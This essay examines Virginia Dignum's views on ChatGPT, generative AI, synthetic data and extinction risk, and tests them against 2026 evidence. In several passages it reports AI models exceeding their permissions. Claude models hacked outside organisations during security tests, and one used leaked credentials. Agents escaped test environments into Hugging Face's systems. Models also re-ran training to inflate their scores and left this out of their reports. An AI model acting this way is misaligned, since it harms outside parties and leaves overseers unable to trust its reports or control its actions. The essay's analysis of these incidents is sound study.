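# Virginia Dignum on ChatGPT and generative AI

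## Who is Virginia Dignum, and how did she respond to ChatGPT's release?

Virginia Dignum is a Portuguese-born computer scientist who holds the chair of responsible artificial intelligence (AI) at Umeå University in northern Sweden and advises international bodies on AI policy. She has studied AI since the 1980s. In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose, and gave most people their first reason to think about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, code or other content. Over the next two years, Dignum commented on ChatGPT in the press, in lectures and in open letters. Many of her objections were to the way people talked about the technology, as though nobody had built it.

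### Career and public roles

Dignum grew up in Portugal as the eldest of five children, and in July 2026 she told the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, that her sense of responsibility came from that upbringing and her years in the Girl Guides. She took a degree in applied mathematics in Lisbon, then moved to the Netherlands in 1987 and took a second master's, in AI. She later taught and wrote software in Swaziland. She received her doctorate from Utrecht University only in 2004, according to the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference. Her technical research concerns how groups of people and software agents divide work, negotiate and follow rules. Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum* mentions a Dutch grant of 2006 for computer models of organisations. People with that training tend to see a piece of software as one member of an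 organisation, and her later views on AI are consistent with this.

At Umeå she directs the AI Policy Lab, which started in January 2024 with partial funding from the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a large Swedish research funder. The lab studies how AI policy and society affect each other and advises on putting regulation into practice (Umeå University, 2024). She also wrote *The AI Paradox*, a book for general readers.

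Several of the advisory posts listed in her biographies have ended. She sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 ethics guidelines prepared the way for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. On 26 October 2023 the United Nations appointed her to its 38-member High-Level Advisory Body on AI as the only Swedish representative, according to Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023). That body has finished its work. A recommendation it made led to the UN's new scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington.

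The ACM, the largest international society of computer scientists, lists Dignum as chair of its Technology Policy Council for 2024–2025 and co-chair for 2025–2026. In 2025 she belonged to an OECD expert group on AI and to the UNESCO group that helps countries apply its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Her academic chair and her position at the lab are certain. Umeå University still lists the UNESCO membership as current, but this is weak evidence for late 2026 because it also lists the defunct UN body as current.

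### Responsible AI before ChatGPT

Dignum had set out her position in two papers some months before ChatGPT appeared. For her, responsible AI places duties on the people and organisations that build and use AI. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the written version of a keynote at that year's Web Conference, she rejected the idea that engineers could give a machine "responsibility" and so relieve its owner of it. In her view, an organisation must answer both for what the system does and for its own earlier decision to use AI in that setting at all. She calls the second matter "question zero". If a town council lets a program rank applications for housing benefit, and the program wrongly turns a family down, the council has to answer for the refusal and for its decision to have a program rank the applications.

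In *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dignum compares an algorithm to a recipe for apple pie. A recipe cannot make a pie by itself, and the result depends as much on the cook and the apples. In AI the ingredients are data, and people choose which data to collect, which model to train and whom to consult. She therefore prefers to describe AI as a "socio-technical ecosystem" made up of the software and the companies, poorly paid data labellers, users and affected citizens around it. In her view, only the human part of that ecosystem can be ethical or trustworthy, so guidelines should address that part.

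She also made giving the public an accurate account of AI's abilities her first priority. Governments, companies and professional bodies had by then issued more than 600 policy documents on AI, and she thought these risked having no effect if people did not understand what the technology could do. Two popular stories worried her. In one, AI is merely the next step in digitisation, a view that suits those who already hold power. In the other, it is a kind of magic, an all-knowing entity that will either solve every problem or destroy the world. She argued that both stories lead people to believe there is little they can do.

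Dignum asks for accuracy, so her own description of AI, which dates from early 2022, should be checked too. She wrote that AI could automate simple tasks, and that a system which correctly finds cancer cells in a scan has no idea what a cancer cell is. Her case for human answerability doesn't depend on either claim, since a manufacturer can be liable for a product that performs very well. She also says in the keynote that AI systems, as tools, are "fully under the control and responsibility of their owners or users", which is more than her case requires. People can be responsible for things they don't control, as a dog's owner is for a bite after the dog has slipped its lead. Dignum partly concedes this in her next sentence, where she says that the systems' potential autonomy and capacity to learn oblige designers to plan for accountability explicitly.

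### What OpenAI had released

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then train further to follow instructions. For the first stage they collect books, news articles, websites and social media posts, and cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed the tokens to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training software compares this forecast with the token that does follow, and changes the numbers slightly so as to lower the penalty

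−[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)],

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of a text and P is the probability that the network gave to each, in view of those before it. If the network gave the true next token a probability of one half, the penalty for that token is 0.69; at one in a hundred it is 4.6. After enough repetitions the network reproduces grammar and style, and a good deal of what the texts describe.

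In the second stage, people write sample answers and rank the model's attempts, and engineers adjust the numbers again to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. The chatbot is an ordinary program built around the model. It gives the model the whole conversation so far as one text, picks a next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

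No step in that procedure compares the answer with the world, which is one reason why the early ChatGPT produced fluent falsehoods. The Digital Humanism Initiative (2023), a group of computer scientists and scholars from the social sciences and humanities, pointed to a second difficulty, on the side of the user. People speak in order to achieve something, and they readily attribute the same intention to anything else that produces language. (Developers have since added web search, other tools and training on problems with checkable answers, so this account fits the ChatGPT of early 2023 better than its successors.)

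### A conversation window

In February 2023 the Portuguese newspaper *Público* interviewed Dignum and Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch alliance for responsible AI that Dignum founded. The article described ChatGPT as "nothing more than a conversation window" through which people exchange messages with an AI model. ALLAI's *Virginia Dignum and Catelijne Muller interviewed by Público on ChatGPT* quotes the line without naming a speaker, so it may be the reporter's summary of what the two women said.

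It described the product correctly. The model behind the window was GPT-3.5, an improved version of one that only a small group of users had tested, as the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) explained. OpenAI added a friendly interface, free to anyone, which greatly raised the public's idea of what the technology could do. But the article in *Público* went on to say that people already felt the effects in education, science, the arts and information technology.

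### The call for a pause

GPT-4, a stronger model, came out in March 2023, and within days the debate had moved from what such systems were to whether anyone should build the next one. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit.

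Dignum opposed the idea in two texts. She coordinated the writing of one, *From fear to action* (2023), by Baum, Bryson and colleagues, which thirteen researchers signed, including Muller. They welcomed the discussion that the letter had started and shared its wish for independent oversight. But they argued that halting future systems does nothing about the systems people already use, whose effects on work and society would probably continue even if development stopped. They also thought the threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was badly placed because it leaves out every other kind of AI, as well as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two early AI agents (models with tools and permissions to carry out a task in many steps) that developers had built on existing language models. They proposed governance instead, with enforceable duties of accountability and transparency over the whole life of a system,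 and institutions to assess the risks.

Part of this criticism is misplaced, because the letter's signatories had asked for governance as well as a pause, including new regulators, auditing, legal liability and the tracking of large computing resources. They never said that a six-month pause alone would produce beneficial AI. The two groups did disagree about whether to restrain the models that laboratories have not yet trained or the uses of those already on the market. Baum and colleagues thought the greater danger lay in "relatively weak AI systems" in irresponsible hands. They singled out programming as a use that called for great caution, because an almost correct program can do more harm than an obviously wrong one. They ended by warning that people easily come to trust generative AI more than they should, and so use it where it does damage.

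The second text came from WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on AI, the humanities and society that Dignum then directed. *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* (Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues, 2023) called for more work on governance and for stable funding of research into the foundations and consequences of large generative models. It argued that the actual impact of current AI should get attention before theoretical risks from superintelligence.

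### "A singular event"

Dignum's assessment was different a few months later. After a meeting at the European Parliament on 25 May 2023, she and sixteen other researchers published IRCAI's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023), a call for action supported by IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana, and several European research networks. *Beyond ChatGPT* described large generative models as "a singular event that is dramatically transforming society and AI at its core", rather than an incremental improvement. It argued that whoever controlled the technology would control the future of science and engineering. It compared Europe's dependence on American models with the disruption of its energy supply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and asked for public money to build European models that matched or exceeded the scale of the state of the art.

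The two views are compatible because the first concerns the interface and the second concerns the model behind it. Both texts also raise the issue of ownership. The seventeen signatories argued that a model encodes values and a view of the world, which Europeans also take on when they rent a model from abroad. But the call's tone is very different from Dignum's warnings against overselling. It described the models as "comprehensive, flexible world models", which is hard to reconcile with the example of the scanner that has no idea what a cancer cell is. Researchers who ask governments for a very large investment have a motive to stress how much is at stake, and each signatory might have written something different alone.

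She was more guarded when speaking for herself that summer. Her keynote at Interspeech 2023, a conference on speech technology, was titled *Beyond the AI hype* (2023). In its abstract she asked whether language models are changing the paradigm of AI, meaning the field's basic idea of how to build such systems, but she left the question open. Her only firm claim was that AI is not an "autonomous entity" and depends on human decisions. Three years later she came closer to answering the question when she told the Carnegie Council that methods that work with rules, plans and causes are just as much AI as data-driven ones, and that people overlook them because data-driven models dominate. When she joined the UN body in October 2023, she hoped for a debate "without fear mongering or down-playing", according to Umeå University, which is close to the aim of her 2022 papers.

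In 2024 she reused the Interspeech title for a talk at Northeastern University in the United States. The slides of Dignum's *Beyond the AI Hype* contain her shortest comment on chatbots: "Manipulation of language is not a proxy for intelligence." Directly below it, she predicts that AI systems will eventually make better decisions than humans, so her doubts about fluent text evidently did not mean she expected machines to stay weak. On the same slide she then raises question zero, whether to use AI at all in a given case, which suggests that better decisions would not be enough to settle it.

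Dignum then compared AI to a car without brakes or seatbelts, with an unlicensed driver, on a road without traffic rules. She told those who fear that regulation slows innovation that cars drive faster with brakes. Elsewhere in the talk, she asked what skills programmers will need to work with models that nobody truly understands. Her comparison is persuasive for machines that their makers know how to stop, but nobody has yet designed the equivalent of brakes for such models.

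## What does she say generative AI can and cannot do?

Dignum gave her fullest account of the technology in 2026, first in a book and then in a blog post for journalists who had asked her about AI "taking control". She accepts that AI already does some tasks better than people. In the post she makes four claims about AI's limits, on patterns, will, scheming and agents. Some of these fit the evidence of 2026 much better than others.

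### The thesis of *The AI Paradox*

In *The AI Paradox* (2026), Dignum argues that as AI grows more capable, people see more clearly what it cannot replace in human intelligence. Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026) quotes her as saying, "AI can replace tasks. It cannot replace being human." According to Tarnoff's review in The Nation, *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* (2026), she rates AI highly at analysing data, logical reasoning and processing language. She thinks it struggles with complex reasoning and the relations between concepts, and also with creativity, empathy and moral judgement. She concludes that no advance in AI will ever fully replace these human traits.

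She also argues that human intelligence grew out of cooperation and life in groups, so anyone who hopes to build a single machine that knows and does everything has misunderstood what intelligence is. She writes that expecting AI to match or surpass human intelligence is like expecting aeroplanes to lay eggs because they keep getting better at flying. She would prefer many smaller, specialised models that work beside people, which would also weaken the few companies able to train large ones.

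If human intelligence includes everything that comes with having a body, a childhood and other people, then no machine will have it, and no test result could prove Dignum wrong. But that tells us little about what machines will do. Aeroplanes replaced ocean liners even though they lack most of the traits of birds. Dignum's claim that AI does complex reasoning badly is easier to test.

### Synthetic data

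In *Feeding the Data Deity* (2026), Dignum questions the belief that AI can advance only with ever more data. Early researchers wrote their models by hand, as rules and logical statements. Those systems were brittle and hard to extend, but people could inspect their assumptions. Once data and computing power became plentiful, researchers began to derive models from data instead. They now generate synthetic data when real data run short, a practice she likens to making offerings to a god.

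Synthetic data are artificial examples used in place of observed ones. Researchers need a model of what they are studying to generate such data, and they then train a second model on its output. Dignum asks why they would not simply use the first model if it is good enough to generate the right data. If it has blind spots, the second model will probably share them. For example, if a hospital has never recorded a certain rare disease, a million artificial patients generated from its records will not help anyone recognise that disease. Dignum does accept synthetic data for testing, protecting privacy and controlled experiments.

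Information theory supports her up to a point. Let W be the state of the world, D the data that people collected about it, and S the samples that a model trained on D produces. Since the world can influence S only through D,

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D),

where I(X; Y) measures how far knowledge of one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The synthetic samples cannot carry more information about the world than the real data did.

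The inequality no longer applies when something outside this chain sorts the samples. Suppose a model solves one type of equation correctly one time in a hundred. Its developers have it produce 100,000 answers, check them all with a program, and train a second model on the thousand or so that are right. The second model can be better than the first, which answers Dignum's question. The method suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Nobody has a comparable checker for hospital records or applications for benefits, so her warning still applies to them.

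### Patterns and ability

In the blog post *No, AI will not kill us all* (September 2026), Dignum says that everything an AI system produces follows patterns in its training data and serves a goal that someone set for it. This is a fair summary of how engineers train AI systems. She goes further in the book, and Tarnoff quotes her as saying that language models do not think or know but "merely simulate patterns extracted from their training data".

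She had developed the point in November 2025 with her husband, Frank Dignum, who works on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act and negotiate with one another. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) wrote that a language model would start to repeat the error that 2+2=5 if engineers fed it a billion documents stating it. In their view, a model makes sense most of the time only because sensible people wrote most of what it learned from. On vaccines or the climate, it may follow whoever publishes the most.

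Mathematics has since provided a hard test of this view. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's model, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

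No training text contained that proof, so training on patterns evidently doesn't limit a model to low ability. The result is also evidence against Dignum's listing of complex reasoning as a weakness, and against the two Dignums' remark that AI agents are "notoriously weak" at working out which arguments support or refute others. Their 2+2=5 example holds for a model that only imitates text, but a proof checker rejects a false sum however many documents repeat it.

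*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, gives better evidence of a limit. It describes an attempt to have models invent a training method on their own. The human benchmark was SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of time on graphics processors and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet connection. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that already knew the technique came closer but still failed to match it, so models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

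One published success is a strict standard, since many human research projects also fail, and Owen and Bye call recent progress "exceptionally fast". But other results agree with theirs. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, argues that agents now do well on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that success in much of research is not easy to verify. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is closer to what Dignum says about judgement than to what she says about reasoning.

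Any such limit may be short-lived. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, which tests AI models, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Will, intention and consciousness

Dignum writes in the same post that there is no evidence of consciousness, will or intentions in AI, and that current designs provide no mechanism for them. The 2025 paper gives her technical reasons. Researchers on software agents have long used a design called BDI, for belief, desire and intention. A BDI program keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, the goals it might pursue and the goals it has committed to. If it has to book a flight from Amsterdam to Paris and finds no sensible route, it can give up instead of sending the traveller through Rome, because the goal and its limits are written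 in the program. An engineer can also read the record and check that the program's actions fit its goals.

An agent built on a language model usually has no such record. When asked to book flights for a conference, it may choose well the first time, but the next time it may book a flight home on the morning of the last day because that ticket was on sale. Dignum and Dignum would therefore put a traditional agent in charge, let the language model handle the practical details of an action, and have the traditional agent check the result.

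The argument shows that nobody wrote intentions into these models in a form that people can read, but it leaves open whether the models have any. A brain has no labelled list of intentions either. Dignum and Dignum make a weaker claim than the blog post, describing the intentions of such systems as "implicit", something that observers infer from behaviour. Tarnoff adds that even the makers of a language model cannot say precisely why it gives a particular answer. He thinks this undermines Dignum's comparison of AI with cars, which a mechanic can open up and understand. If he is right that the models are this opaque, people should also be slower to declare what a model lacks.

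Dignum's claim that there is no evidence of consciousness in generative AI is well supported. Saying that there is no mechanism for it assumes that someone knows which mechanism produces consciousness, and scientists have no agreed theory of that. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not help answer the question, because a system might find one without wanting to, just as a chess program wins without wanting to.

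In its review of *The AI Paradox*, Kirkus Reviews reports that Dignum answers those who warn of catastrophe, such as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, by pointing out that AI lacks humanlike motives and drives. But a system can pursue a goal persistently without them, as a chess program does, and for safety that matters more than whether it has wishes. In November 2025 the two Dignums listed difficulty sustaining work on long tasks among the weaknesses of AI agents, but in the security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, single runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

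### Scheming in test settings

A model schemes if it pursues an aim that it hides from the people who oversee it. Dignum says that reports of scheming, or of models resisting shutdown, come from artificial test settings in which researchers prompt the behaviour. She describes what they observe as "a pattern in text, not a decision".

Her caution about frequency is sensible, because experimenters who set out to provoke a behaviour learn little about how often it happens unprovoked. The largest search so far also gives her some support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Staff scanned roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. In those four, they found no sign that a model had hidden its actions or had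 goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it has given METR wide access for an independent inquiry.

The word "prompted" fits less well, because nobody at Epoch AI asked the two models to mislead anyone. When they could not improve on the existing method, both repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning records include statements that this would falsely inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Fable 5's final report mentioned the repeats in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye do not decide whether this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. It falls far short of scheming, but it was misleading and arose during ordinary work.

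Researchers can also test whether a model's words are only a pattern in text. Anthropic's team restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its incident and changed the evidence it saw. During the incident, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Under later questioning, it acknowledged possible harm more readily if the questioner said that no outside observer would see the answer. These results don't prove an intention, but they suggest that something other than the stated reason was driving the actions, a possibility that Dignum's phrase excludes.

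### What people make possible

Dignum says that people grant AI agents the computing power, energy, money and access rights they need for hacking and acquiring resources. "Agents do not escape," she writes. If a company releases agents with broad permissions and no oversight, she regards the result as a failure of governance, not a property of the technology. She made the same case to the Carnegie Council by comparing AI to the weather. People can only take an umbrella against rain, but they build AI, so they can build it differently or not at all.

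Dignum uses two stories to illustrate what she thinks goes wrong. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and set no limits, so his food and family turned to gold too. In the story of the paperclip maximiser, which she takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a very capable machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible and uses up everything within reach to do so. In both cases the system picks whatever action scores highest on its goal, and unstated limits don't affect the score. Dignum reads the paperclip story as a lesson in specification, not as a prediction. She says people can build a car that reaches 300 km/h and still enforce a limit of 30 km/h in front of a school.

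Some of Anthropic's evidence fits this well. The testers had told the models they had no internet connection, but the connection was open, which Anthropic's first report, in July, attributed to a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. The models had no instructions on which systems they were allowed to attack. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers reran parts of that episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often.

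"People permitted it" explains how a model reached the internet, but not why the models discounted plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real. Stating the limits was not always enough either. Anthropic's researchers later built simulated exercises, including one that could only be solved by going outside the stated limits. Of the models they tested, Mythos 5 was the most willing to act against systems that were off limits. When they replicated an incident, it was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These rates come from simulations and may not carry over to the real world.

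Misconfiguration does not explain every case, because it played no part in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took a series of unauthorised actions.

Dignum's claim also depends on two meanings of "made possible", which can mean either permitting something or merely failing to prevent it. A householder who leaves a window open makes a burglary possible but does not let the burglar in. In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 used login details that had leaked from an outside organisation and that nobody had granted it. The people in charge remain answerable for the damage, as Dignum insists. But they need to know how a model behaves when it finds access they didn't grant, and they can't learn that from a list of the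 permissions they gave it.

She says that researchers on software agents have understood and addressed this kind of design failure for thirty years. Dignum and Dignum are more cautious in their paper, where they write that some of those methods are difficult to apply as long as AI agents are black boxes whose behaviour nobody can reason about. They also warn against treating social norms as a fixed set of constraints. For example, everyone accepts that a man may break the speed limit to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth. An agent needs to know more than the speed limit to recognise such exceptions.

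### The flash crash

Dignum thinks the realistic danger is a legitimate task that runs out of control, and her example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices plunged that afternoon and regained most of the loss within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could step in. She thinks unsupervised agents running a payment system, power grid or supply chain could fail in the same way.

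The 2010 crash is a good example, and it does not depend on any view about machine minds. It also goes beyond the Midas story, in which a single wish lacked a limit. Each trading firm had given its own program a goal, and the interaction between those programs caused the crash. Dignum and Dignum had this kind of failure in mind when they criticised developers for designing and testing agents one at a time.

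They give concrete examples of older remedies. Suppose someone wants to avoid a visitor to the university, and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should check its own records rather than write to the visitor and explain who wants to know. Traditional agent languages have separate message types for these two requests, but an agent that communicates in ordinary English may confuse them. For a fleet of delivery trucks, they recommend an auction in which each truck's agent bids its cost for delivering a parcel and the lowest bid wins, so that agents with separate interests still produce a good result for the whole fleet.

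In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Piergiuseppe Fortunato (2026) uses a more recent case to argue against the idea that human permission settles the matter. He recounts how around 1,200 agents in an OpenAI research environment found a way to communicate through shared infrastructure and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Agents eventually left their test environments and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argues that each decision to hand a task to an agent can be rational, but together such decisions leave people with formal authority and little effective control. Liability law requires an actor, an action and a harm, and he thinks it will be hard to apply when the cause is spread over thousands of interactions. Dignum's demand for accountability faces the same difficulty, since someone first has to work out which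 of many people should answer for a result that none of them chose.

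## Why does she put present harms and corporate power before extinction?

On 8 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces that month's alarm largely to Coxon's resignation. Journalists from at least five countries asked Dignum about such numbers, and on 12 September she answered them all in a post on Thinking in Public. She thinks the numbers are worthless as estimates, and that attention to them hides harms that governments and companies are already causing.

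### What a probability needs

According to Dignum, estimating a probability requires a model of the process, a reference class (a set of comparable past cases) and data to calibrate the estimate against. A company that insures houses against fire has all three. It knows how fires start, has records of many thousands of similar houses, and can check whether about one in a hundred of the houses it rated at 1% a year burned. Nobody has any of these for extinction by AI. She concludes that a published figure of 10, 20 or 99% is a personal belief, usually that of someone with a professional or commercial stake in the answer. She thinks this is why the figures span the whole scale. She adds that experts forecast distant, unprecedented events badly even in fields with much clearer definitions.

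Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, supports her on the matter of definitions. He writes risk as

R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what people stand to lose, and V is how vulnerable that is to the hazard. E is clear enough here, since it includes every human life. But the hazard is simply "AI", which he thinks is far too imprecise a word. A terrorist who designs a virus with a chatbot's help is one hazard, and a swarm of agents that takes over computers is another. Each needs its own H. Forecasters could do better than the headline figures by estimating such events separately, and time would soon show whether they were right about some of them.

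Meanwhile, governments and laboratories have to choose what to do, even if they choose to do nothing. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, and founded an institute for mathematicians who want to work on it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined its advisory panel because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He argues in the institute's favour that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be 0.001 × 8 billion, or eight million.

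More generally, suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L that otherwise has probability p. The precaution is worth taking if p × L > C, or p > C/L. The people deciding only need to know whether p is above C/L. If that threshold is one in a thousand, someone who thinks p is 10% and someone who thinks it is 99% should both take the precaution.

It would make a difference if reasonable answers went as low as one in a million, and Dignum's argument doesn't rule out such answers. Such calculations are also easy to abuse. With eight billion lives at stake, almost any invented percentage will justify almost any project, much as Pascal argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies a life of faith. Dignum is right to ask for evidence, because nobody has shown that mathematicians can lower the risk by 0.1%.

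She goes further and says that there is no empirical evidence of existential risk from AI. A similar remark became the headline of a Portuguese column, SOL's *Não há evidência científica de que a IA vá exterminar a humanidade* (2026). A lack of evidence counts against a danger only if the evidence should have appeared by now. Nobody alive can have observed human extinction, so its absence from the record is not evidence either way. Smaller failures could appear first, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, parts of which Gowers found disturbing, may be one.

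Dignum's premises imply that nobody knows how likely AI is to kill everyone, so the risk could be large or small. Yet she titled her post "No, AI will not kill us all". That is a confident forecast, and she has no more of a model, reference class or data for it than Hubinger has for his 10%. The second half of her title is more cautious: "But handing companies control without accountability might." Read literally, it concedes that the outcome is possible and disputes only who would be to blame.

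### Insiders and their record

Others agree with the remark about people with a stake. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, judges the record differently. He contrasts the critics who called AI a con or a bubble with the experts who predict catastrophe. He used to side with the critics, but now writes that the experts "have an excellent track record at predicting the future".

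Bregman's point has some force against anyone who said the models would stop improving. But a forecaster who correctly predicted that AI would write software was right about only the first step of the argument for catastrophe. The later steps, from great ability to loss of control and then to extinction, remain untested. Dignum also does not fit easily among the critics he targets, since she predicted in 2024 that AI systems would eventually make better decisions than people.

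Motives are a poor guide in any case. Benthall notes that the September alarm came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public. A month earlier, a Shanghai news site had used the same share sales to explain why the heads of those companies had stopped warning of doom and become optimistic (The Paper (澎湃新闻), in *专访｜AI伦理学者* (2026), an interview with Dignum). If the share sales can explain both the alarm and its absence, they don't explain either. Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, shares Dignum's wish to hold companies answerable but thinks it much simpler to suppose that the insiders are genuinely afraid. Coxon, after all, gave up his job. Scholars who study present harms also have a professional stake.

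### Nuclear war, pandemics and enslavement

Dignum then looks for the cause in each of the usual scenarios. AI can contribute to a nuclear exchange, she says, only if a state has connected automated systems to its warning or launch procedures and removed the human decision, which would be a policy choice. AI can make the knowledge needed for a biological weapon easier to get, but an attacker must still obtain materials, make the agent, contain it and spread it, and authorities can regulate and detect these physical steps. She calls this risk "real and worth managing".

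An AI could enslave people only if it had goals of its own and independent means of pursuing them, and she says no such entity exists. She thinks the realistic danger is a state or organisation using AI to watch and coerce people. She considers this an old danger, with AI as a new means, and refers readers to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology.

Her analysis is useful because it shows where people can intervene. A government can keep people in the launch procedure, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can check its customers. But she goes too far when she writes that the cause "is not the capability of the system". Most disasters have several causes. A laboratory that carelessly gives wide permissions to a weak model gets a broken spreadsheet, but the same carelessness with a very capable model could do far more harm. The harm depends on both the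 carelessness and the capability, even if the carelessness deserves the blame.

Accountability is also hard to apply to extinction because it works largely through hindsight. People find out what went wrong, someone is held responsible, and others become more careful. None of this can happen if nobody survives. Biilmann thinks it least likely that the world would go from normal life to extermination without intermediate accidents. If he is right, courts and regulators will have smaller disasters to learn from; otherwise, they will need to act before there is any damage to judge.

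### Three scandals without generative AI

For Dignum, the evidence lies elsewhere, in harm that organisations have already done with software. She gives three cases.

The first is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. A disproportionate number had a migration background. Some families lost their homes, and some had children taken into care. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials had used applicants' nationality in a system that scored applications for risk. They had also kept records of the dual nationality of some 1.4 million people. The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

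Dignum blames "an automated risk system" for the accusations, but the system's role was to select applications for officials to examine. A harsh reading of the law ruined many families, because a parent who could not document a small part of the costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. A parliamentary committee blamed legislators and judges as well as the tax administration. Her conclusion that people were responsible still holds, but better software would not have been enough to prevent the harm.

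Robodebt, the Australian case, used simple arithmetic. From 2015, the government compared people's yearly income in tax office records with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. When it lacked fortnightly figures, it divided the yearly income by 26.

Suppose a woman earns $20,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those months. The program spreads her $20,000 over the year and assumes that she earned about $769 in each of the 26 fortnights. Let the benefit be $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 (these rates are invented). The program then calculates that she was entitled to only

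600 − 0.5 × (769 − 150) ≈ $290

a fortnight, and that she received about $310 too much. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of roughly $4,000 for money she was fully entitled to. Averaging gives the right answer for people whose income hardly changes, but people who need benefits for part of a year are mostly people whose income does change. To clear themselves they had to find old payslips.

In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". The commission also connected the scheme with deaths, as Dignum says.

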